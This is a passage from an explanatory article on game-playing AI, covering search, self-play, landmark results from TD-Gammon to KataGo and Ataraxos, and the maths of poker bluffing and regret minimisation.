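# Game-playing AI that beats human experts, and what it shows about goal-directed AI

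## What a game is, and what counts as beating an expert

Game-playing AI research builds programs to play games such as chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, usually to match or beat strong human players. The work is about as old as the electronic computer. Claude Shannon presented a design for a chess program in 1949, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), and in the same year Arthur Samuel started a checkers program that learned from experience. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and programs for poker, several computer strategy games and the board wargame Stratego have since beaten leading players.

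Games suit this research because, as Tesauro (1995) pointed out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the inputs and the measure of success are clear-cut, and a computer can easily simulate the board, the rules and the outcome. They also interest AI safety researchers because a program that plays to win is goal-directed, or at least appears to be, in that it chooses actions because of the outcome they lead to. Few other machines combine that behaviour with a written objective and a measured success rate. How much these programs show about goal-directed AI depends on what they achieved, and "beats humans" can mean several quite different things.

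### Playing, looking ahead and learning

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the field's general definition of a game. A game has a set of players and a set of states. A state is everything that is true of the game at one moment, including every player's hand in a card game. Each player has a set of actions and a set of observations, which are the parts of the state that the player can see. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after the players act, and a reward function gives each player a number. The definition also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Player i tries to maximise the expected sum of γ^t × r(i,t), where r(i,t) is that player's reward at step t. In chess, γ is 1 and the reward is zero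 until the last move, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A policy is the rule a player uses to choose its next action from what it can observe; "always take one" is a policy, though a poor one. A value function estimates how well the game will end for a player from a given position. Here, V(n) is the value to the player about to move with n stones left, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. V(0) is −1 because the other player has just taken the last stone. V(1) and V(2) are +1. With three stones left, either move gives the opponent a winning position, so V(3) is −1. With four or five, the player can leave three, so V(4) and V(5) are +1. The best policy is to leave a multiple of three whenever possible.

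Search means examining continuations in this way when choosing a move. A search can run to the end of the stone game but not of chess or Go, so programs for those games stop partway and use an estimated value instead of the true one.

A program could also find the multiple-of-three policy without anyone working it out beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the program starts with some policy, perhaps a random one, plays many games, and makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. It plays these games in a simulator, which for five stones is a few lines of code. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, so it improves as the program does. Learning is harder because the reward arrives only at the end of the game, so the program has to divide the credit among all the earlier moves.

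TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, dealt with that problem by learning from the difference between successive predictions. A neural network took in the position and produced an estimate, Y, of how the game would end. For each roll of the dice the program scored every legal move and played the one with the best estimate, for both sides. After each move it changed the network's weights, w, by

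α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

Here α is a small step size and ∇Y(k) is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate made at step k. If the position looks better after the move than before, the update raises the earlier estimates. λ (between 0 and 1) sets how quickly the correction fades for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

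At first the network played both sides at random, and a game could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. For the stronger versions that played grandmasters, Tesauro added hand-designed features of the position and, from version 2.0, a short search.

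He also thought the dice had helped. They lead the program into varied positions, whereas self-play in a game without chance can settle into a narrow range of positions and produce "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results".

### Kinds of game

Which of these methods works depends a good deal on the game. In chess, Go and checkers, every player sees the whole state, which is called perfect information. Backgammon also has perfect information, despite its dice. Poker and Stratego have imperfect information, meaning that some of the state is hidden from some players. Rock-paper-scissors does too, because each player moves without knowing the other's choice. The amount hidden varies enormously. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, count 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em and more than 10^33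 possible arrangements of the pieces in Stratego.

Games also differ in their payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Plaat lists poker and StarCraft as non-zero-sum, which seems wrong for the forms that programs have mostly played, because the chips one poker player wins come from the other players, and a one-on-one StarCraft match has a winner and a loser. Hanabi, a card game in which all players share a single score, is fully cooperative. Diplomacy mixes competition and cooperation, since its seven players compete for one map but any two of them may do well by working together for a while.

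Games also differ in the number of players, which affects both the theory and the difficulty, and in timing. Chess players take turns, but in real-time games such as StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io everyone acts at the same time, so a program may win partly by being quick.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A player who knows the winning move in the stone game can announce it beforehand and still win. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice can be beaten, so good play has to be random. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. For example, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper".

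A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. For two players with strategies p and q, this means that u₁(p, q) ≥ u₁(p′, q) for every alternative p′, where u₁ is the first player's expected payoff. The same condition must hold for the second player, with q varied instead of p. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third.

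Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses than equilibrium play would when facing the opponent best suited to beat it. Suppose somebody plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average of +0.25 a round, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing all three equally often at random has an exploitability of 0.

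Zero exploitability guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but not that it will win as much as it could. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often averages zero against an opponent who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every round. DeepMind (2022), describing its Stratego program DeepNash, wrote that a perfectly unexploitable player has a worst-case win rate of 50%. The guarantee is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. In a Nash equilibrium with three or more players, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two who change together may still hurt a third.

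In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but paper beats rock, so the three moves can't be ranked from strongest to weakest. A self-play program that trains only against its latest version can get stuck in a cycle like this, with each version beating the one before it but the program not improving overall.

### Four claims

Solving a game is the strongest result anyone can establish about it. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when we know the result of perfect play but have no strategy that achieves it. It is weakly solved when we also have such a strategy from the starting position, and strongly solved when we have one for every position that can arise. The stone game above is strongly solved. Checkers, with roughly 5 × 10^20 positions, is weakly solved, and perfect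 play by both sides leads to a draw.

To build the proof, the team worked backwards from the end of the game and computed the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They also searched forwards from the start for lines of play that led into this database. The search could ignore most of the possible moves, because a strategy for not losing needs only one good reply to each move the opponent might make. Tournament checkers has about 300 three-move openings, and the proof needed 19 of them. The project ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break because the computers of the 1990s were too slow.

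The resulting player never loses, but it doesn't necessarily win most often because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, the proof tree may not include a way to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake.

A program is unexploitable if no opponent, human or machine, can beat its strategy on average. A complete solution to a game gives such a strategy, and a good enough approximation can too. In 2015 researchers computed a strategy for two-player limit hold'em poker so close to equilibrium that a human lifetime of play would be too short to detect the difference. No match can establish this kind of result. It requires calculating how much the best possible opponent would win, which nobody can do exactly for games the size of Go or Stratego. A thorough search that finds no winning opponent is some evidence that a program is unexploitable, but it isn't proof.

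Superhuman play means reliably beating the best people, and expert level means playing as well as strong human specialists. Both terms compare a program with particular humans at a particular time. Neither implies that the program is unexploitable, and some programs well beyond the best professionals have had weaknesses that ordinary players could exploit. Perfect play also isn't necessarily superhuman by this definition, since a perfect checkers player would draw every game against a person who made no mistakes.

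### What a match can show

Match results are the natural evidence for expert-level and superhuman play, and longer matches generally provide stronger evidence. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. If two players are equal and never draw, a given one of them will win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, so that score alone is weak evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Excluding the draws, an equal player would do at least that well about 0.03% of the time. This calculation assumes that the games were independent, but the team acknowledges that they were not.

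The Elo system turns scores into a scale. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 0.5. Ataraxos scored 17 points out of 20, or 85%. Setting 0.85 equal to the right-hand side gives 10^(−d/400) = 0.15/0.85, and so d = 400 × log₁₀(0.85/0.15), or about 301 points. The number looks more exact than it is. With only 20 games, a conventional 95% range runs from roughly 170 points to more than 600. Elo also places all players on one line, so it has no way to represent a rock-paper-scissors relation among them. A program can lead a rating list by a wide margin and still have one opponent who beats it.

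What counts as beating an expert also depends on who the expert was. Marion Tinsley dominated checkers for some four decades. He narrowly beat Chinook, the program from Schaeffer's group, in 1992, and withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness. Chinook took the title, but the unfinished match left open which of them was better.

Beating the top players on an internet ladder may be a smaller achievement than beating the top chess players, because a niche game may not have attracted as much talent. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, by 189–67 and 32–18. Under the Elo formula, those scores correspond to gaps of about 180 and 100 points. The program is clearly ahead of the people who play Generals.io, but the game's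 public leaderboard has a little over 5,000 players, by Straka and Schmid's count.

The rules have to be the same for both sides, and they have to be the rules of the real game. In 2022 a program beat world champions at bridge, but in a simplified version without the bidding, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. It is less clear whether stamina should count as strength or as an artefact of the format. Bill Robertie, a former world backgammon champion, rated TD-Gammon a few hundredths of a point per game worse than the best humans, but would have favoured it in a long session because it never gets tired or careless. Sokota and colleagues tried to remove the effect of fatigue by spreading their 20 games over three weeks, and they paid Niemeijer extra for each win and draw to give him a reason to try.

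The three weeks also gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, an opportunity that published matches most often lack. A human who meets a program for the first time doesn't know where it is weak. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had time to prepare between games, but he found no reliable way to win. This makes the result stronger evidence than the same score in one afternoon would have been, although it still comes from one player and 20 games. The Generals.io program was tested this way for longer, over two months on the public ladder, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings.

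TD-Gammon's match results are a good example of evidence for expert-level play. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games against Robertie. These results put the program close to the best human players but not ahead of them. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought its positional judgment was far better than his own. Tesauro could check such opinions by playing out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and comparing the averages. Experts changed a standard opening move as a result. But better judgment in some positions does not establish better results over whole games.

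### Landmark results

The table counts a program as superhuman only where it beat leading players by more than luck would easily explain. By that standard, Deep Blue showed only expert-level play. It beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997 after losing to him 4–2 the year before, and a six-game match that close can't show that it was reliably better. By 2007, however, Schaeffer and colleagues listed chess among the games with superhuman programs. The table gives Go the later date of 2017 because AlphaGo added a 3–0 win over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that year.

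The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus both defeated leading professionals. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of AlphaStar at StarCraft II and OpenAI Five at Dota 2 more modestly, as proficiency and challenging top players. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, finished in the top 10% of an online league, which only just qualifies as expert level.

| Game (program) | Year | Players | Claim earned |
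|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon (TD-Gammon) | 1995 | 2 | Expert level |
| Checkers (Chinook) | 1996 | 2 | Superhuman |
| Chess (Deep Blue) | 1997 | 2 | Expert level |
| Othello (Logistello) | 1997 | 2 | Superhuman |
| Checkers (proof) | 2007 | 2 | Solved, weakly |
| Limit hold'em poker | 2015 | 2 | Unexploitable, very nearly |
| Go (AlphaGo) | 2017 | 2 | Superhuman |
| No-limit hold'em poker (Libratus) | 2017 | 2 | Superhuman |
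| No-limit hold'em poker (Pluribus) | 2019 | 6 | Superhuman |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | 2019 | 2 | Expert level |
| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | 2019 | 10, in two teams | Expert level |
| Stratego (DeepNash) | 2022 | 2 | Expert level |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | 2022 | 7 | Expert level, borderline |
| Generals.io | 2026 | 2 | Superhuman |
| Stratego (Ataraxos) | 2026 (match played in 2025) | 2 | Superhuman |

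## Search and self-play in chess and Go

A search in chess or Go has to stop well before the end of the game, so a program must choose which continuations to examine and estimate the value of the positions where it stops. For decades programmers wrote the rules for both by hand. Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind replaced most of these rules with learning from self-play, and Go programs went from strong amateur level to well beyond the best professionals.

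### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and its opponent has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions, with higher numbers better for itself. The positions after A score 3 and 5, and the positions after B score 2 and 9. An opponent who judges positions the same way will pick the lower score, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. The program should play A, even though B could lead to the highest-scoring position. Minimax repeats this calculation at every level of a larger tree of moves, taking the highest value where the program moves and the lowest where the opponent does.

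Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has calculated that A is worth 3, it evaluates the first reply to B and gets a 2. The opponent can hold B to 2 or less, so B can't be better than A, and the program can skip the remaining position whatever its score. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to evaluate all four positions.

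A chess position offers roughly 35 moves on average. If every position offered exactly 35, a search eight moves deep (four by each player) would end in about 2.3 trillion positions. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta would need to examine only about 3 million of them. Real programs don't know the perfect order, but they can approximate it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading chess program, uses a shallow search to sort the moves for a deeper one. Stockfish also uses chess knowledge, such as the value of a captured piece, to cut branches at the risk of missing the best move.

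When the search stops, a traditional program scores the position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. The sum means little in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program first plays out any pending captures and checks.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, combined search with an evaluation function. Its custom chess chips examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second, and its builders chose and tuned the features of the evaluation function with help from grandmasters. Plaat traces this design back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

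Speed was only part of what made such programs strong. The version of Stockfish that Silver and colleagues tested in 2017 examined about 70 million positions a second, fewer than Deep Blue, but played far better. Two decades of work had improved its evaluation of positions and its choice of which lines to follow. That work was specific to chess, so adapting such a program to another game took a great deal more human effort, and the approach never worked well for Go.

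### Monte Carlo tree search

A Go board has 361 points, so there are far more moves to consider than in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who is ahead in the middle of a game. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, didn't need one. It judged a position by playing the game out many times with more or less random moves and counting the wins. According to Plaat, this upset researchers who were used to minimax, because sampling deliberately leaves some moves unexamined. The method made Go programs much stronger, but they still couldn't beat champions.

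DeepMind's later programs used a neural network in place of the random games. The network takes a position and produces a probability P for each move, which is a first guess at the policy, and a value v for the position. The program builds a tree of positions and stores three numbers for each move: P, the number of visits n, and the average value Q of the positions the search has reached through that move.

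1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once, to get v and the values of P for the next moves.
3. It goes back along the path, adding 1 to each n and averaging v into each Q. A good result for one player is a bad one for the other, so the value switches sides at every step.

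The score in step 1 is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network likes but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

Suppose N is 100, c is 1.5, and Q runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. One move has Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and 60 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.60. Another has Q = 0.45, P = 0.2 and 9 visits, so its score is 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.75. The search therefore explores the second move, although its results so far are worse. If its Q stayed at 0.45, the first move would have the higher score again after 11 more visits. If the new visits gave better results, its Q would rise and the search would keep exploring that move.

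The constant is a slight simplification. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) used 1.25 plus a term that grows with the logarithm of N, but that term adds only about 0.04 after 800 simulations.

When the simulations are finished, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is usually safer than playing the move with the highest Q, whose average may be high only because of one or two lucky estimates.

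Averaging is the main difference from minimax. Silver and colleagues argue that it suits neural networks, whose estimates are sometimes badly wrong. Minimax can carry the largest error through to the final decision, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average. This plausibly explains why their program worked, but alpha-beta search can also work well with neural networks. Stockfish adopted a small neural network for its evaluation in 2020, kept its alpha-beta search, and has won most of the leading computer championships since.

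### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) presented the first AlphaGo. The team first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. They then improved the network through self-play, which adjusted it towards winning instead of matching human choices. Next, they trained a separate value network to predict who would win the self-play games. During a match, the tree search used both networks and fast playouts like those in earlier Go programs.

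AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol was a much stronger player than Fan, and he expected to win easily when he played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. He lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth.

One of the two moves from the match that became famous was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, in a spot that most professionals would not have considered. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, called it creative and unique. The move is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than reproduce the human games it had learned from. It probably didn't decide the game, because another professional, An Younggil, also admired Lee's reply and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards.

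Some of AlphaGo's moves looked like mistakes because they gave away points. But AlphaGo was maximising its estimated probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points.

In the fourth game, Lee's position looked poor until move 78, when he wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's formation. Gu Li, another top professional, said he had not foreseen the move at all. Right after it, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. It replied badly, but its estimate did not collapse until move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very weak moves and resigned at move 180, when its estimate had dropped below 20%.

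David Ormerod, who analysed the games for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that the search had missed the crucial line. Under the selection rule, the search rarely visits a move with a very low P, and a few visits may not reach far enough to show that the move works. The program then continues to report a high average. The weak moves that followed are also typical of Monte Carlo programs. Once every sensible continuation appears to lose, the move with the best average may be one that works only if the opponent overlooks something obvious.

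### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, used no human games. DeepMind (2017) also removed the random playouts and the hand-designed inputs, leaving only the black and white stones as input, and merged the policy and value networks into one. Training began with random play and took about three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per search, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2024). AlphaGo Zero then beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, as Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

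AlphaZero followed within two months and extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Its training works like this. The program plays a game against itself, running a search before every move. For each position it stores the search's visit counts, converted into probabilities π, and the final result z (+1, 0 or −1, as before). It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

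l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where p(a) is the probability that the network gives to move a and the sum runs over all moves. (z − v)² is the error in the predicted result. The sum with its minus sign is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. c‖θ‖² discourages large weights, and its c has nothing to do with the c in the selection rule.

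For example, suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program runs 800 simulations, and the moves receive 160, 560 and 80 visits, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is about 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched π exactly. Training therefore raises the probability of the second move, which the search rated more highly than the network did. If the network had also valued the position at 0.1 and the player to move went on to win, the squared error would be 0.81, and training would raise v as well.

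A program can teach itself in this way because the search uses information that the network guiding it lacks. The search applies the rules to work out the position after each move, and when a line reaches the end of the game, it uses the true result instead of an estimate. In the stone game, an untrained network's estimate for a position with two stones left would be no better than a guess, but a search of one move would find the win. Training stores that result in the network. A search from three stones can then use good estimates for one and two stones to find that three is lost, and training adds this result to the network as well. Accurate values spread backwards from the end of the game, and each improvement in the network allows the next search to look further ahead with the same number of simulations.

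The process is not guaranteed to correct every error, because the network learns only about positions that come up in its own games. Tesauro saw this danger in self-play without dice. AlphaZero deals with it partly by adding random noise to P at the start of each search and, during training, by choosing moves with probability proportional to their visits instead of always playing the most-visited move.

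Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play shogi. AlphaZero started with the rules, a network whose layout matched the grid of the board, and a rough figure for the number of legal moves, which the team used to set the amount of random noise in its search. It generated its training games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs. In chess, it played 44 million games in nine hours and surpassed the Stockfish chess program after four hours.

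In 100-game matches at one minute a move, AlphaZero had these results.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, nearly 900 times fewer than Stockfish. The match was not entirely even, because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, Stockfish had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions, and a fixed minute per move prevented it from spending more time on hard decisions. DeepMind later repeated the match over 1,000 games with longer time controls, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. This confirmed that AlphaZero was stronger, but suggests a smaller lead of around 50 points. No human played in any of these matches, so the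 claim that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess rests on its beating a program that was already much stronger than any person.

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out what position each move leads to. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the current board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third produces P and v from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The tree search runs entirely on hidden states.

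During training, the program runs the model five steps forward, using the moves played in a stretch of a recorded game. At each step it compares the predicted reward, value and move probabilities with what the game and the searches produced. The hidden state only has to support the right predictions. It need not correspond to a real board, and it may not be possible to reconstruct the board from it.

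MuZero works without the rules only inside its search. A real game engine still runs the games it plays, supplies the legal moves in the current position and reports who won. The engine isn't available inside the search, so MuZero can consider illegal moves there and even continue past the end of the game. In practice, the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur.

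MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. It also set new records across 57 Atari video games, which had no usable set of rules supplied. Its learned model supported longer searches better in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and its Go play kept improving when they allowed up to 10 seconds, as it did when the search used the real rules. In the Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, which they attributed to a less accurate model.

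They also tested whether search helps a network learn. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, they trained several networks with different numbers of simulations per move, then evaluated all of them with 50. Those trained with more search improved faster, so the extra search had improved the networks themselves. Even six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for a network to learn effectively. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method that uses no search, the program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. This is only one video game, but it supports the explanation above better than match results can, because a match doesn't show how much of a program's strength comes from its network and how much from its search.

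The 2019 version of MuZero assumes that a given move always has the same effect, so it cannot represent dice rolls. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test it on games with hidden information.

### KataGo and Shin Jin-seo

DeepMind's Go programs no longer play in public. KataGo, an open-source program, is now generally thought to be the strongest Go program. Its creator, the American computer scientist David Wu, refined AlphaZero's training method. KataGo estimates the final margin in points as well as the probability of winning, which has made it a popular training tool for professionals.

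In July 2026 the Korea Baduk Association marked ten years since the Lee match with a three-game series in Seoul between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won 2–1, starting each game with a handicap of two extra stones on the board. Korea JoongAng Daily put this advantage at roughly 18 points, and evaluation software gave him a 99% chance of winning before his first move. Headlines such as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* left out the handicap, although the article explained it.

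The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning again passed 99%, but he then made a mistake in one corner that lost him the game, and he resigned after 245 moves. In the second, he chose a standard sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to complicate the game. He won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. KataGo played better than Shin even in the two games he won, since he began each with a lead of about 18 points and KataGo cut that lead by roughly 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

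Before the series, he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible". That is true of normal play, though amateurs have beaten KataGo by exploiting particular blind spots. Afterwards, according to The Korea Times, he said that his victory didn't compare with Lee's single win in 2016 and that he couldn't confidently say he would beat KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap. He thought the victory showed, "even in a small way", that humans could still hold their own.

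His caution about a rematch is reasonable. A player with only a 30% chance per game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin had also never beaten a program of similar strength in practice with the same handicap, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. But some analysts had suggested before the series that a human might need six stones, and two wins with two stones make a gap that large hard to believe, at least under these time limits. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, gave some of the credit to a decade of training with AI. He thought even three stones would have been difficult without it.

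Shin also suggested that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", since it did not take desperate risks when it was behind. This may be partly right, because a program that starts 18 points down can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, and a search built on the assumption that the opponent plays equally well does little to favor the moves a human is most likely to misjudge.

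## Bluffing and hidden information in poker and Stratego

A position in chess or Go has practically the same value however the players reached it, so AlphaZero's search can stop partway and estimate the value of the position it has reached. This shortcut fails in poker because the value of a hand depends on what the opponent thinks the player might hold, and therefore on what the player would have done with other cards.

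### A bet on the river

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. Suppose the pot holds $100 when the last round, the river, begins. The first player is equally likely to have the best possible hand or a worthless one, and can bet $100 or check (decline to bet). The second player has a hand that beats only the worthless one, and can answer a bet by calling (matching it) or folding (giving up the pot).

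A call risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus the bet. If a fraction x of the first player's bets are bluffs, a call earns on average

200x − 100(1 − x) = 300x − 100 dollars.

By calling, the second player loses $100 on average if the first never bluffs, breaks even if a third of the bets are bluffs, and gains $50 if the first player bets with every hand. The pot, the bet and the second player's cards are the same in all three cases, so we can't value the position without knowing how the first player would have acted with the other hand.

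Likewise, whether the first player should bluff depends on how often the second player calls. A bluff wins $100 against a fold and loses $100 against a call, so it breaks even when the second player calls half the time. In equilibrium, the first player bets every strong hand and half of the worthless ones, so a third of the bets are bluffs, and the second player calls half of the bets. For a bet of b into a pot of p, the share of bets that are bluffs is b/(p + 2b) and the calling rate is p/(p + b). With a half-pot bet, the first player therefore bluffs less (a quarter of bets) and the second player calls more (two thirds of bets).

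A first player who never bluffs averages $50, because the second player folds to every bet. One who bets every hand also averages $50, because the second player always calls. The equilibrium mix averages $75 whatever the second player does.

This calculation uses only the payoffs, not anyone's beliefs or a wish to mislead, and the first player could announce the bluffing rate beforehand without losing anything. Bluffing at poker therefore doesn't show that a program intends to deceive anyone. Showing that a program deceives people in conversation, which Diplomacy makes possible, requires separate evidence.

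### Learning from regret

Regret matching finds such frequencies through repeated play. After each round, the program calculates what each action would have earned against the opponent's actual move and subtracts what it did earn. The difference is the regret for that action. The program adds up each action's regret over the rounds and chooses actions in proportion to these totals, treating negative totals as zero.

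Suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Rock has a regret of 0 because it was the move played. Paper would have drawn, for a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 2. In the next round the program plays paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. If it then plays scissors and loses to rock, it adds 1 to the total for rock, 2 to the total for paper and nothing to the total for scissors. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next mix is one sixth rock, one half paper and one third scissors.

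The mix may never settle, but the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game where both players learn this way, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. If neither player could have gained more than a cent a round by switching to some fixed strategy, neither average strategy is exploitable for more than two cents a round.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which dates from 2007, does this separately at every decision point. In poker, a decision point is defined by everything the player can see: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The method is called counterfactual because it weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would have led to that point if the player had been trying to reach it. In the river example, if the second player folds too often, the first player builds up regret for not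 bluffing and bluffs more. The second player then builds up regret for not calling. The bluffing and calling rates swing up and down, but their averages settle at the equilibrium.

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, used a sampled version of CFR, described in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018). The program played simulated hands against itself, starting with random actions. In each hand, one side tried every action at each of its decision points, while the other side sampled one action from its current mix. The program then added to each action's regret the difference between that action's value and the weighted average value of all the actions. The two sides then swapped roles. Skipping most of the branches with very negative regret made the process about three times faster.

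CFR is practical for limit hold'em, which has about 10^13 decision points. Researchers had nearly solved that game by 2015. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10^161 decision points. Programs usually handled this size through abstraction, which means solving a smaller version of the game and using that solution to play the real one. A program might treat a bet of $101 as $100, and a king-high flush as a queen-high flush.

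*DeepStack* (2017), by Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, describes a test of four abstraction-based programs against an algorithm called local best response. The algorithm has access to how the program would act with every hand, and chooses its reply as if no more betting will follow. All four programs lost an average of more than 3 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Folding every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, and professionals consider 0.05 a sizable margin.

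### Solving part of a game

A program could avoid some of this loss by starting with a rough strategy for the whole game, which poker researchers call a blueprint, and then calculating a more detailed strategy for the part it reaches. Chess programs do something similar on every move. With hidden information, though, the program can't treat that part as a separate game.

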